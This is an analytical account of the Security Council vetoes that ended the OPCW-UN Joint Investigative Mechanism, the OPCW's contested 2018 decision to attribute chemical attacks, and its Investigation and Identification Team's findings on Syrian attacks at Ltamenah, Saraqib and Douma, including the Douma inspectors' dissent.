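The October vote took place two days before the Mechanism was due to deliver its report on Umm Hawsh and Khan Shaykhun. Vassily Nebenzia, the Russian ambassador, asked the Council to adjourn until 7 November so that members could read the report before deciding the Mechanism's future. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism* reports that eight members voted against adjourning and four in favour. Nebenzia then vetoed the extension, but he promised that Russia would accept clear and incontrovertible evidence of guilt, and said the Council could vote on the extension again once members had discussed the report.

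Supporters of an early vote wanted to avoid repeating the delay of 2016, when the Council renewed the Mechanism late. Uruguay's ambassador recalled that it had taken six months to get working again, by which time many experienced staff had left. Sweden counted 60 allegations that still needed attention. Britain also objected to waiting on principle, arguing that members should not make an investigation's renewal depend on its findings. That seems right, since investigators are not fully independent if they know that a permanent member is waiting to read their conclusions before renewing their contracts. But Russia had a reasonable case on the timing. A vote on 7 November would still have left ten days before the mandate expired, and Bolivia fairly asked why anyone would table a draft knowing it would fail.

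By 16 November the report had been published, with its finding against the Syrian government, and the United States had revised its draft. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions on Extending Mandate*, the new version stressed high methodological standards and encouraged the investigators to share information on armed groups with UN counter-terrorism bodies and to tell the Council whenever they could not reach a site.

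Russia and China sought much more in their draft, which welcomed Syria's "full and profound cooperation" and regretted the lack of site visits and the gaps in the chain of custody. It would have required the Mechanism to send teams to Khan Shaykhun and Sha'irat airbase, and to report every three months on chemical weapons held by armed groups.

The meeting turned into a dispute over which draft to vote on first. Russia asked for its own draft to be voted on second, lost that vote by seven to three with five abstentions, and withdrew the draft. After Russia vetoed the American draft, Bolivia reintroduced the Russian one, which got four votes, from Bolivia, China, Kazakhstan and Russia. It failed because a resolution needs nine votes, as Sanders-Zakre explains. The UN's summary wrongly attributes the defeat to a permanent member's negative vote.

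Japan made the last attempt the following evening. Its draft would have extended the Mechanism's mandate for 30 days and asked the Secretary-General to propose, within 20 days, changes to its structure and methods that reflected the views of Council members. Twelve members voted for it. Russia vetoed it, Bolivia also voted against, and China abstained. The mandate lapsed at midnight.

### Who ended the Mechanism

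Russia has never accepted the blame for the Mechanism's end. Nebenzia said that his country had helped to create the Mechanism and wanted to keep it, but that the American draft would entrench its flaws. He compared the case against Damascus to the American case against Iraq nearly 15 years earlier. Interfax's *Russian official accuses U.S. of killing OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism for Syria* (2017) reports that Georgy Kalamanov, a Russian deputy minister, told an OPCW conference in The Hague on 28 November that the United States had killed the Mechanism by blocking the Russian, Chinese and Bolivian draft. He also said that "absolutely groundless" accusations against Damascus encouraged terrorists to stage further attacks.

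In reply to Russia's complaint about the investigators' methods, the American ambassador, Nikki Haley, said that Russia found flaws only when the evidence pointed to Syria, not when it pointed to Islamic State. The Russian draft supports her claim. According to the UN's summary, the draft asked for visits to Khan Shaykhun and the Syrian airbase but not to Umm Hawsh, the site of the attack blamed on Islamic State, though the investigators had not been there either. The British ambassador, Matthew Rycroft, said that Russia would not accept any investigation that blamed its ally.

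Other Council members shared Russia's technical complaints. China wanted better working methods, Egypt wanted site visits, Ethiopia had doubts about the seventh report, and Kazakhstan thought the Mechanism needed changes. The Japanese draft is the best test of Russia's sincerity because it offered to address these complaints. Egypt, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan all voted for it. Haley said that some of its language was virtually the same as Russia's own text. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017), Nebenzia replied that he had warned members he could not support a short technical extension, and that any extension had to correct the flaws.

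That answer is weak. A thirty-day extension would not have committed Russia to anything, and Russia could have used its veto again in December if it disliked the proposals. Russia's reforms also depended on the Mechanism still existing. The United States voted against the Russian text, but so did six other members, and four more abstained. Each of Russia's three vetoes blocked a draft that at least eleven of the fifteen members supported.

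The Secretary-General could still investigate without a Security Council vote, under a 1987 General Assembly resolution. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, an advocacy group, urged him to do so in its statement *UN Security Council Vetoes are Normalizing Chemical Warfare* (2017). Ban Ki-moon had used that power in 2013, though for an inquiry that could not name attackers.

### The failed replacements of April 2018

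Early in 2018 the United States and Russia each circulated a draft resolution to create a successor, which both drafts called the UN Independent Mechanism of Investigation. Neither draft came to a vote until reports of a chemical attack on 7 April in Douma, an opposition-held town near Damascus, prompted the Council to act, according to Security Council Report's *Syria* (2018). On 9 April the American representative told the Council that Russia had cast 11 vetoes in defence of Assad's government, according to the United Nations summary of the meeting.

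The Security Council voted the next day. The United Nations' *Following Three Draft Texts on Chemical Weapons Attack in Syria* records twelve votes for the American draft, with Russia and Bolivia against and China abstaining. Russia justified its veto by saying that the United States was trying to recreate the old Mechanism without meeting the standards of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The Russian draft would also have set up investigators for a year to gather evidence. But the Security Council would have assigned responsibility itself, according to JURIST's *UN Security Council rejects three proposed resolutions on the crisis in Syria* (2018). Russia could therefore have vetoed any finding. Britain called the draft a "distraction". Seven members, three of them permanent, voted against it. A separate Russian text on the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission to Douma also failed.

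The United States, Britain and France then bombed Syrian chemical weapons sites. On Saturday 14 April Russia asked the Council to condemn the strikes, but its draft resolution failed, the fourth to do so in a week according to Security Council Report. As in April 2017, governments had acted on their own intelligence before any international body had named an attacker, but this time there was no international body set up to name one.

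### The vote in The Hague

The OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, had begun to say in public that his organisation might identify the perpetrators itself. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* quotes him calling the lack of attribution a "major gap" and suggesting in London that there might be good reasons to clarify the OPCW's role. The idea appealed to Western governments because Russia had no veto in the Conference of the States Parties, where a decision needed only two-thirds of the votes cast.

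On 30 May 2018 eleven countries, including Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and the United States, requested a special session. China, Iran, Russia, Syria and Venezuela questioned their motives in a joint statement. The session opened on 26 June with 152 states attending. Britain had a particular interest in it because of the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, that March. It put forward the main draft with the support of 30 other countries.

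The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) shows that opponents of the British draft had few votes. The Conference adopted the agenda by 98 votes to 9. Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment to the British draft, but none got more than 23 votes, and at least 76 states voted against each one. Russia and China withdrew a rival draft in favour of one from Burundi. On 27 June the Conference adopted the British draft as decision C-SS-4/DEC.3 by 82 votes to 24, and Burundi then withdrew its draft.

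Kalamanov's delegation objected that 111 of the OPCW's 193 members had not supported the decision. The number is correct, but the Convention requires two-thirds of the members that vote, not a majority of all members. With 106 states voting, the draft needed 71 votes and received 82. *Chemical weapons*, McLeish's chapter on events in 2018 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that another 26 states abstained. Had abstentions counted as votes, the draft would have failed, with 82 out of 132, or 62 per cent.

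The 24 states that voted against were also more varied than Russia's usual partners, and included India, South Africa, the Philippines, Botswana, Namibia and Uganda. India had helped defeat all five amendments but still voted against the unamended text, so its vote is hard to read as loyalty to the Syrian government. The sponsors had a lawful majority but had not convinced a sizeable part of the membership.

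Paragraph 10 of the OPCW's decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), gave the Technical Secretariat the new task of putting in place "arrangements to identify the perpetrators" of chemical attacks in Syria. The Conference also condemned the four attacks that the Mechanism had attributed to the Syrian side. It reasoned that these attacks proved "by direct implication" that Syria had not declared and destroyed all of its chemical weapons, and demanded that Syria do so.

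### Whether the Convention allows it

Russia objected mainly on legal grounds. Kalamanov told the Conference that no organ of the OPCW had a mandate to say who had violated the Convention, and that members could create such a mandate only by amending the treaty under Article XV. He argued that only the UN Security Council could take coercive measures against states, and that attribution was an important part of that power. Iran also argued that the Convention gave the Secretariat no right to attribute responsibility. Ecuador wanted consensus for any decision that might amount to an amendment.

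Syria could have blocked an amendment without Russia's help, because under Article XV an amendment fails if a single member votes against it at the amendment conference. The difficulty of amending the treaty does not make the Russian reading wrong, but it explains why it mattered so much whether the existing text was enough.

The Birmingham law lecturer Orakhelashvili (2020) makes the fullest case against the decision in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties*. He starts from the sound principle that an international body has only the powers its members gave it. A vote can therefore satisfy every rule of procedure and still be invalid if the organisation had no power to take the decision, as the International Court of Justice held in 1996 in a case about the World Health Organization.

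Orakhelashvili concedes that the OPCW's general task of ensuring that members implement the Convention is broad enough that attribution is "not inherently outside" it. His objection concerns the powers of the particular organs. He argues that verification covers what a state possesses and whether its declarations are true, not the attribution of acts committed in a war. A finding that a government used a chemical weapon presupposes that it had one, which is what verification is supposed to establish. He also cites the rule that inspectors must work in the least intrusive manner possible.

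The distinction between possession and use does not fit the Convention well. Article I bans making, holding and using chemical weapons in the same list. Part XI of the Verification Annex sets out procedures for investigating alleged use. The decision cites paragraph 26 of section D, which requires inspectors to report any information they find that might help identify the origin of the weapons used. The Convention therefore gives inspectors a task beyond establishing whether a chemical was released.

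But paragraph 26 is narrower than the Conference's decision. It covers information that inspectors collect while investigating the use of a weapon, and it refers to the weapon's origin, not the attacker. The origin may not identify the attacker, since a chlorine cylinder may come from a factory that had nothing to do with the attack. Yet the 2018 decision instructed the Secretariat to identify the perpetrators "by identifying and reporting on all information potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons, as if the origin would show who had used them. No article of the Convention explicitly provides for a standing team to identify perpetrators.

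In the supporters' reading, the duty of the OPCW's governing bodies to deal with breaches fills the gap. Article VIII requires the Conference to review compliance and the Executive Council to consider cases of non-compliance. In Syria, neither could do this without knowing who had released the chlorine. The International Court of Justice accepted a comparable inference in 1962, when it held that UN organs could set up peacekeeping operations, which the UN Charter never mentions, because they belonged to a kind of activity that the Charter did authorise. Orakhelashvili accepts this test and thinks that attribution fails it, but the Council's duty to consider non-compliance suggests that it passes.

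Russia's weakest point is its claim that only the Security Council may attribute attacks. Naming an attacker coerces nobody, and the 2018 decision left sanctions and the use of force to the Security Council. The Executive Council's duty to refer grave cases to the Security Council also makes little sense if the OPCW may not first form a view of what happened. The rule about intrusiveness governs how inspectors behave on a site, not what they may conclude. Orakhelashvili's appeal to past practice fails because he cites the OPCW's failure to attribute chemical attacks in Iraq in the early 1990s, when the organisation did not exist until 1997.

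The decision therefore looks lawful, though it stretches the text. States that voted against it could believe in good faith that a change this important needed broader agreement than 82 votes. Malaysia's ambassador, whose government is not listed as voting for or against, later called it a "rushed job". The session lasted two days, and the Convention requires a 24-hour pause to seek consensus before a vote on substance. Orakhelashvili could not tell from the documents whether delegates had tried to reach consensus. When he asked, the OPCW's press office told him only that they had followed all the rules.

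### The fight over the budget

The opponents could next challenge the decision through the budget. All members share the OPCW's costs, so states that thought the decision unlawful would still have to help pay for it, and a member whose arrears reach two years of contributions loses its vote. Russia complained that the budget had grown by four million euros to fund attribution. The Secretariat planned to raise about 1.3 million more in voluntary contributions for the work in 2019.

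In October 2018 the Executive Council voted on the draft budget for 2019. The budget received 27 votes in favour and 5 against, with 8 abstentions, one vote short of the required two-thirds of all Council members. A Russian alternative got 6 votes. The states behind the June decision had been wise to take it to the Conference, where abstentions do not count against a proposal.

In November, the Conference rejected three amendments from Iran and Russia, then adopted the budget by 99 votes to 27, with 18 abstentions. China and Russia had also proposed that a working group review the plans for carrying out the June decision. That proposal failed, with 30 votes in favour, 82 against and 31 abstentions.

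Member states also voted, 94 to 26, to set up a special fund for computer systems to support the attribution work. On 13 April 2018, three days after the Security Council votes on Douma, Dutch military intelligence had caught Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters preparing to break into its networks, and had escorted them out of the country. The Dutch defence minister made this public in October. Fernando Arias, who had succeeded Üzümcü in July, told the Executive Council that the Secretariat had found no sign that anyone had obtained information. Western members condemned the operation. McLeish found no mention of it in Russia's published statements.

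The OPCW got the money, but its practice of deciding by consensus weakened. A conference to review the Convention followed immediately and ended on 30 November without an agreed report. France issued a declaration on behalf of 57 states and Russia issued one on behalf of 26. McLeish describes a third group that stayed quiet, either because its members had no strong view on attribution or because they saw no way to reconcile the two sides.

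### What the new mandate covered

Despite its broader opening words, paragraph 10 let the Secretariat investigate only attacks in Syria where the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemical weapons were used or probably used, and on which the Mechanism had not issued a report. The Conference pointed to four such attacks: three at Ltamenah on 24, 25 and 30 March 2017, and one at Saraqib on 4 February 2018. The 2013 Ghouta attack remained outside the scope of investigation, as it had under the Mechanism.

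The wording leaves it unclear whether the Mechanism's undecided cases, such as the attacks at Kafr Zita and Binnish, can be reopened. The Mechanism had reported on these attacks, so on a strict reading nobody could reopen them. The Investigation and Identification Team, which the Secretariat set up to carry out paragraph 10, has described its scope a little more broadly. In the Team's fifth report, the OPCW (2026) refers to incidents on which the Mechanism "had not reached a final conclusion", which would include the undecided cases.

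The Team establishes facts, and the Executive Council and the Conference decide what those facts mean for Syria as a member. The Team cannot convict anyone or make a final finding that Syria has broken the Convention. The Secretariat must also preserve information and give it to the IIIM, the body that the UN General Assembly set up in December 2016 to prepare case files on crimes in Syria. Prosecutors can use that material in courts that have jurisdiction.

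The Team also cannot force anyone to hand over evidence. It asks members for documents and access under the Convention's article on cooperation with the OPCW, and relies on them to agree. This seriously limited the Team in Syria, whose government had voted against the decision and called it "based on deceit". No Syrian government cooperated with a Team investigation until after Assad fled in December 2024.

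### Attacks outside Syria, and the case of Ukraine

The Conference created a much weaker arrangement for every other country. Paragraph 19 of the decision affirms that the perpetrators should be identified wherever a chemical attack occurs on a member's territory. Under paragraph 20, however, the Director-General can provide experts to help identify them only if the member investigating the attack asks. The Conference also held back from naming culprits for two attacks outside Syria that it condemned in the same decision, in Kuala Lumpur and, a year later, in Salisbury, though it did name the nerve agents used.

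Paragraph 20 would have been useless in Syria because it requires a request from the state concerned, and the Syrian government, the main suspect, would not have invited experts to identify it as the perpetrator. The paragraph suits a state that believes a foreign army has attacked it, such as Ukraine, which Russia invaded in 2022.

The OPCW's published reports on Ukraine have so far identified the chemical but not who used it. In November 2024 it reported that laboratories had found CS, a riot control agent, in a grenade and in soil from a trench near the front line. It reported CS in further samples in February and June 2025. The Convention allows police to use such agents but bans them as a method of warfare, so their presence in a trench points to a breach. All three reports came from technical assistance visits, the kind of help the OPCW gave Britain after Salisbury, in which inspectors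 confirm what a substance is. The Syrian team has no authority to investigate further because paragraph 10 covers only Syria.

Russia, now a possible subject of such an inquiry, has held the same position since 2018. TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* reports that Russia's representative told the Executive Council's 110th session that any effort to identify violators goes beyond the Convention, and that the 2018 decision applied only to Syria. But paragraph 20 of that decision covers any member investigating a possible chemical attack on its own territory, and Ukraine could make a request without a vote in the Security Council or the Conference.

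## The Investigation and Identification Team's first four reports, 2019 to 2024

The Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. In remarks on the Team's first report, its coordinator described a small group of staff and supporting experts from every region of the world (OPCW, 2020). The Syrian government would not let the Team into the country. Even so, between April 2020 and January 2023 it published three reports attributing five attacks to Syrian forces.

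| Attack | Weapon | People harmed | What the Team identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah, 24 March 2017 | Sarin bomb | At least 16 | Su-22 aircraft from Sha'irat airbase, 50th Brigade of the 22nd Air Division |
| Ltamenah, 25 March 2017 | Chlorine cylinder | At least 30 | Air force helicopter from Hama airbase |
| Ltamenah, 30 March 2017 | Sarin bomb | At least 60 | Su-22 aircraft from Sha'irat airbase, 50th Brigade of the 22nd Air Division |
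| Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine cylinder | 12 | Air force helicopter under the control of the Tiger Forces |
| Douma, 7 April 2018 | Two chlorine cylinders | 43 killed, dozens more affected | At least one air force helicopter from Dumayr airbase, under the control of the Tiger Forces |

The Tiger Forces were an elite formation that the Syrian command moved from front to front.

### What "reasonable grounds" requires

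The Mechanism had used three loosely defined grades of certainty, but the Team used a single standard, "reasonable grounds". In the first report, the OPCW (2020) explained that the Team would name a perpetrator only if it had enough reliable information, consistent with whatever else it knew, for "an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably believe" that the person or organisation was involved.

UN commissions of inquiry commonly use this test. The Team called it consistent with the standards of criminal prosecutions, but that is true only of their early stages. The Team's examples were issuing an arrest warrant at the International Criminal Court and detaining a suspect under the European Convention on Human Rights. A conviction requires much stronger proof. For Ltamenah, the Team claimed somewhat more than the test required, saying that it could not identify any other plausible explanation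 for the evidence.

The Team also had to decide what "perpetrator" meant. In English, French, Russian and Spanish, the word used in the 2018 decision can imply criminal guilt, while the Arabic text refers to those who used the weapons. The Team chose a factual meaning that covered any person, group or government directly or indirectly involved, including organisers and sponsors. It left the OPCW's governing bodies to judge Syria's compliance and the courts to judge criminal guilt. The coordinator made the same distinction between facts and legal responsibility when presenting the Douma findings (OPCW, 2023).

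This distinction makes little practical difference to a government. Once the Team had found that a Syrian aircraft dropped sarin, the Executive Council had little left to decide about compliance. But the distinction matters a great deal to an individual, because a prosecutor would have to prove what a particular officer knew and intended. The officer would also have a chance to answer, whereas the Team heard no defence.

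The team nevertheless tried to keep records that a prosecutor could use. It stored its files on a network with no outside connection, logged access to them, and had full interview transcripts translated into English to catch interpreters' mistakes.

In the public versions of its reports, the Team gave ranks, units and bases but blacked out the names of individuals, including Syrian commanders and rebel leaders. It even blacked out the president's name in one quotation from Syria's state news agency. The missing names are in classified annexes that all OPCW members, including Syria and Russia, may consult under the organisation's confidentiality rules. Withholding the names protects people who have not been tried, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the Team's claims about particular officers.

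### Choosing cases and writing rival scenarios

By June 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission had found 39 incidents in which chemical weapons were used or probably used. The Team removed the six for which the Mechanism had named a perpetrator, leaving 33. It kept the Mechanism's undecided cases, and so adopted the broader reading of its mandate from the start.

The Team then ranked the incidents by casualties, the quality of the existing evidence and the type of chemical. It drew up a provisional list of nine: two attacks at Al-Tamanah and one at Kafr Zita in April 2014, one at Marea on 1 September 2015, the three at Ltamenah, and those at Saraqib and Douma. It started with Ltamenah because the Conference had singled out those attacks and they were close together in time and place. Its fourth report, in 2024, covered the Marea attack. The Mechanism had already attributed an earlier mustard attack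 on the town, on 21 August 2015, to Islamic State.

For each attack the investigators set out possible explanations and then looked for evidence for and against them. They began the Ltamenah investigation with four:

- Someone had prepared a chemical weapon elsewhere, brought it to the site and used it there.
- An aircraft had dropped it.
- Someone had launched or spread it in another way.
- There had been no chemical attack, and someone had added chemicals to the site later to blame one side.

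The Team also considered whether a rogue unit might have acted without orders. Rebels had a possible motive for staging an attack, since they could expect it to provoke outrage against the government. Under the Convention, staging an attack with a real chemical weapon still counts as using one, so the Team would have had to name any rebels who did this.

The Team received allegations that rebels and rescue workers had contaminated sites, filmed fake attacks and trained civilians to imitate symptoms. Some allegations named individuals, but the Team found nothing to connect them with Ltamenah. The Syrian government did not respond when the Team asked for supporting information.

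The investigators compared the scenarios using evidence about the fighting, the weather, the munition and its impact, the aircraft and its route, the victims' symptoms, the remnants, and the chemical samples. They gave more weight to agreement between these kinds of evidence than to any single item. This is a sensible way to handle material from a war zone, although several weak pieces of evidence add little if they all come from the same source.

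### Investigating without entering Syria

OPCW officials met a Syrian delegation in Beirut in February 2019, and the Team's coordinator explained the new mandate. The Syrians replied that they disagreed with the 2018 decision. When the OPCW proposed including the coordinator in talks in Damascus that May, Syria refused him a visa. Fernando Arias, the Director-General, postponed the talks and invited a delegation to The Hague. In June the deputy foreign minister, Faisal Mekdad, wrote back to repeat Syria's position.

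The Team sent further letters asking for details of any Syrian criminal investigations into chemical attacks and offering to meet officials wherever they liked. In October 2020 it asked for flight logs from around Saraqib and for access to the pilots and commanders involved. It had received no reply by April 2021, when it finished its report on the Saraqib attack. Syria also refused the Team access to the sites in Douma.

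Arias's staff pointed out that the Convention and Security Council resolution 2118 obliged Syria to cooperate. Syria could answer that identifying perpetrators was not part of the OPCW's lawful work. The Team drew no conclusion about guilt from Syria's refusal to cooperate. This was fair, because a government that sincerely thought the Team illegitimate might have refused even if it was innocent.

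The Team therefore had to rely on sources outside Syria's control. For Ltamenah it received help from 16 governments, interviewed 20 people, and used the Fact-Finding Mission's samples and the Mechanism's archives. It also approached human rights groups, Syrian organisations and the White Helmets, the rescue service that the Syrian government accused of staging attacks. The World Meteorological Organization supplied weather reports. On the mornings of the two sarin attacks, light winds and a layer of cold air near the ground would have helped keep the vapour from dispersing.

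Flight spotters were particularly useful to the investigators. In opposition-held areas, networks of observers watched airbases, listened to pilots' radio traffic and warned civilians where an aircraft was heading so that they could take shelter. Sensors and intercepted communications added to this information. The networks' records could show when an aircraft had left a base and what type it was, but not what it was carrying, so the investigators had to link the flight to a munition on the ground.

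Other people had handled most of the physical evidence before the inspectors received it. The OPCW (2017) acknowledged in the Fact-Finding Mission's report on the 30 March attack that complete, direct and immediate access to a site offers the best chance of collecting good evidence. At Ltamenah, months sometimes passed before the inspectors received an item. The Team tried to reconstruct what had happened to the items before then from videos of their collection, which specialists dated and located, and from interviews with the people who had handled them.

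Outsiders cannot check some of this evidence. The Team did not name every government or institute that helped it, and it classified the annex on the Ltamenah sarin. Readers of the public reports often have to trust that "various sources" were independent of one another.

### Ltamenah: from aircraft to base to brigade

Ltamenah is a village about 15 km from Khan Shaykhun. In late March 2017 it was a supply point for the rebel offensive that came within 5 km of the city of Hama. The three attacks on Ltamenah took place within a week, as government forces rushed in reinforcements. The sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun followed days later.

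According to spotters and other flight data, a Su-22 left Sha'irat airbase between 5.30 and 5.45 a.m. on 24 March and attacked Ltamenah. Witnesses heard a military aircraft and then an impact that sounded different from an ordinary bomb. Only the Syrian air force flew the Su-22 in that part of Syria, and both Su-22 squadrons at Sha'irat belonged to the 50th Brigade. The Team could therefore trace the attack to the air force from the type of aircraft, and to the brigade from the base, without knowing who the pilot was.

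The Team also needed evidence that the aircraft had dropped sarin. The Fact-Finding Mission had received six pieces of metal from the crater, and munitions specialists thought two of them might come from a chemical weapon. The Team set one aside because it could not establish the fragment's origin or full chain of custody. The other was a heavy metal cone. Specialists measured its shape from images and concluded that it probably came from the nose of an M4000, a 350 kg bomb made in Syria to carry chemical agents.

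The M4000 has two compartments separated by a membrane. The front one holds DF, the main sarin precursor, and the rear one holds isopropanol and hexamine. Before the crew loads the bomb onto an aircraft, a paddle inside it breaks the membrane and mixes the contents. On impact, about 3 kg of TNT opens the casing. Syria said it had destroyed or used all of these bombs by November 2013. It claimed to have converted 2,000 chemical bombs into conventional ones, but it had no documents or physical evidence that would have allowed the OPCW to verify this.

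The remnants from 30 March are the best physical evidence in the Team's first report. They included a fuze that had worked normally on impact, two filling plugs and part of a mixing paddle. The plugs were intact and hard to open, and laboratories found chemicals associated with binary sarin inside them. The paddle assembly contained similar traces, along with the kind of grease needed to lubricate its axis. Anyone faking this evidence would have had to do more than put sarin on the outside of scrap metal. The sarin from both days also matched the Syrian production process, based on much the same comparison the Mechanism had made for Khan Shaykhun.

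The Team considered whether rebels might have salvaged contaminated fragments from a Syrian test range. Fighters close to Islamic State had reached the area around one range, but the Team could not confirm that they had captured the range itself. According to its information, Syria had tested the M4000 there with mustard agent, not sarin. The Team also made a good argument that anyone who went to that trouble would have publicised the result, yet almost nobody heard of the 24 March attack until inspectors began asking about Khan Shaykhun. Its further suggestion that competent forgers would have arranged a proper chain of custody is weaker, because people can plan a deception well and still handle the evidence badly.

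The chlorine attack of 25 March was harder to prove. A cylinder broke through the roof of a hospital built into a cave, the only place in Ltamenah that offered surgery. A surgeon who was operating at the time died a few hours later. About 15 to 20 minutes before the attack, spotters warned that two helicopters were coming from Hama airbase. Witnesses saw one of them drop the cylinder. According to intercepted communications, the helicopter was flying at just under 4,000 metres.

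The Team could not retrieve the cylinder, so it worked from images. Specialists estimated that the cylinder was about 38 cm across and that the hole in the roof was at least 50 cm wide. Three examiners independently compared dents and marks, and agreed that the cylinder filmed inside the hospital was very probably the one later filmed outside. Soil near the impact contained more chloride than soil 50 or 150 metres away, but the chemical evidence did not show where the chlorine came from. A medical expert read the records of 33 patients but could not say with high confidence, from those records and the images alone, that chlorine had caused their symptoms. This finding therefore depends more on witnesses and flight data than the two sarin findings do.

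The Team could not establish the full chain of command for any of the three attacks on Ltamenah, or who had ordered them. It had heard that the Tiger Forces were involved on 25 March but could not corroborate this well enough to conclude that they were. It also had information that on 21 March senior Republican Guard officers had passed on orders to prepare items for the defence of Hama to former members of Branch 450, the unit that had stored and mixed Syria's chemical weapons. The Team wrote that the commander-in-chief, a post held by President Assad, issued the orders for chemical attacks, though he might have delegated the authority. Its general account of how the Syrian command worked makes high-level approval likely, but a prosecutor would still need evidence of a specific order.

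### Saraqib: the commander's unit

On the evening of 4 February 2018, people in Saraqib, a rebel-held city in Idlib province, heard a helicopter and then something tumbling through the air. There was no explosion. The Team traced 12 people who had suffered from exposure to chlorine. On 3 February, opposition forces had shot down a Russian aircraft nearby, and air strikes on the area had increased.

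In its second report, the OPCW (2021) traced the chain of command further than it had for the chlorine attack at Ltamenah. A military site called al-Mujanzarat had no recorded flights until 27 December 2017, when helicopters began flying from it, on some days more than 50 times. The Tiger Forces used it as a forward base and regularly flew up to eight helicopters there. People who knew one colonel's voice recognised him on the radio as the man running the operations room. According to the Team's information, he and his brigadier-general had given pilots direct orders for air strikes in 2017 and 2018. The Team also heard that the brigadier-general had asked for chlorine bombs for 4 February, but could not corroborate this and did not rely on it.

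Syria told the OPCW in 2018 that terrorist groups had staged the attack. It described videos in which supposed victims later appeared relaxed among fighters, and gave the coordinates of a tunnel that it said held chemicals. The Team investigated these leads and found no support for them. It also examined a suggestion that someone had dropped the cylinders from a radio mast more than 200 metres high and then moved them. The mast was over 2 km from the site, and nobody offered evidence for the suggestion.

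A military expert advising the Team thought both sides had a possible motive, so motive did not help much in deciding between the two scenarios. The government might have wanted to revive a stalled offensive or punish the city for the downed aircraft, while armed groups might have wanted to draw attention to weeks of heavy bombing.

Two cylinders lay near two shallow craters. By morning the first was about 47 metres from its presumed crater, and the Team could not explain how it had got there. The Team excluded that cylinder and based its finding on the second, which lay about 5 metres from a crater. The second cylinder's front end was bent at roughly 45 degrees, and parts of a metal frame with fins were still attached to it. Munitions specialists thought it had fallen from a considerable height and bounced.

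The Team argued that its doubts about the first cylinder had no bearing on the second. This is not entirely convincing, because if someone moved the first cylinder during the night, investigators should be more cautious about everything else at the scene. But fragments of the second cylinder's frame lay around its crater at first light, and witnesses had heard objects fall the previous evening, so it is less likely that someone placed the second cylinder there.

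A chemist who had not worked on the samples before told the Team that chemistry alone could not rule out staging, because pesticides, weedkillers and household bleach can leave some of the same compounds as chlorine gas. But most of the chlorinated compounds were close to the second crater, the pattern resembled that at Ltamenah, and the grass had withered in a way consistent with chlorine. The Team also had specialists study the terrain and model how the gas would have spread, to check witnesses' and victims' accounts, according to an OPCW summary (2021).

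### Douma: two cylinders and 43 deaths

Douma is the deadliest and most disputed of the five attacks. It took place on 7 April 2018, when government forces were close to retaking the city, the last large rebel stronghold near Damascus. The Fact-Finding Mission's inspectors reached Douma that month and reported in March 2019 that someone had probably used chlorine as a weapon. The Team spent two more years investigating who was responsible.

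According to the third report (OPCW, 2023), at least one helicopter dropped two yellow cylinders between 7.10 and 7.40 p.m., and each hit a three-storey residential building. One struck the rooftop floor of an occupied block and burst without going all the way through. Very high concentrations of chlorine spread quickly through the building and killed 43 people whom the Team could name. Some estimates put the death toll at 50, according to Arab News' *Syrian regime guilty of chemical attack on Douma, weapons watchdog concludes*.

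The other cylinder broke through the roof of an uninhabited building into the flat below. It ruptured partly and leaked slowly, so the gas only mildly affected the first people to arrive. The Team concluded that the Tiger Forces controlled the helicopter and that it had come from Dumayr airbase.

To reach this finding, the investigators reviewed more than 19,000 files, statements from 66 witnesses and data on 70 samples. They examined chemical traces at the two buildings and victims' symptoms, and compared the cylinders' design with that of cylinders from other attacks. They also modelled the trajectories. In this kind of modelling, engineers simulate falls from different heights and angles to see which could have left the cylinder and the building as they were found. The Team also carried out real drop trials and examined other ways the cylinders could have reached the buildings.

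According to the Bangkok Post, Syria suggested either that rebels and emergency workers had brought in dead bodies and filmed them, or that the chemicals came from an Islamist weapons factory that had been hit. The Team said it had followed up suggestions from Syria and other governments but had found no concrete information to support them. When it announced the report, the OPCW (2023) stressed that several separate lines of analysis had led to the same conclusion.

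### The inspectors' dissent

The more serious challenge came from two former OPCW inspectors who had worked on Douma. They objected to the Fact-Finding Mission's conclusions, and internal documents that supported their objections leaked in 2019.

One was an engineering assessment by an inspector who thought it more likely that someone had placed both cylinders by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them. He thought the damage to the cylinders did not match the damage to the roofs. He also thought an exploding shell was a more likely cause of the hole in the first roof, because nearby buildings had similar holes. If he was right, there was no chemical attack from the air, and the obvious suspects were the rebels who then controlled Douma.

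The second document recorded a June 2018 meeting with toxicologists, who thought the victims' reported symptoms did not match chlorine exposure. Chlorine has a strong smell and irritates people at once, so those who can escape it usually do. A severe buildup of fluid in the lungs often takes hours to develop. Yet videos apparently taken soon after the attack showed dozens of people lying dead close together, some with foam around their mouths. A nerve agent would explain such rapid deaths, but laboratories had found none.

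The two documents make a stronger case together than either does alone, because they cast doubt on both how the cylinders arrived and what killed the victims. The inspectors also complained that managers had left dissenting views out of the published report. An OPCW inquiry concluded in February 2020 that the Mission had done most of its analysis after the two men had stopped working on it. Arias said the evidence did not support their views.

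That reply explained why the inspectors might have reached a different conclusion but did not show that their technical arguments were wrong. The Team's 2023 report addresses those arguments more directly. Its simulations and drop trials test the claim that the cylinders could not have fallen from a helicopter. It also found very high chlorine concentrations, which offers an answer to the toxicologists, because a large release inside a building can overcome people before they escape, which is much less likely in the open air.

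Both answers depend partly on models, which are only as accurate as the measurements they use. The Team could not return to the buildings to take new measurements, and the cylinders were lost during its investigation. Later findings about the helicopter also could not settle the complaint about how managers had treated the original inspectors. Because the OPCW asks governments to accept its judgement, it should be able to show how it dealt with disagreement among its own experts. Its position would have been stronger if it had published the dissenting assessments with its reasons for rejecting them.

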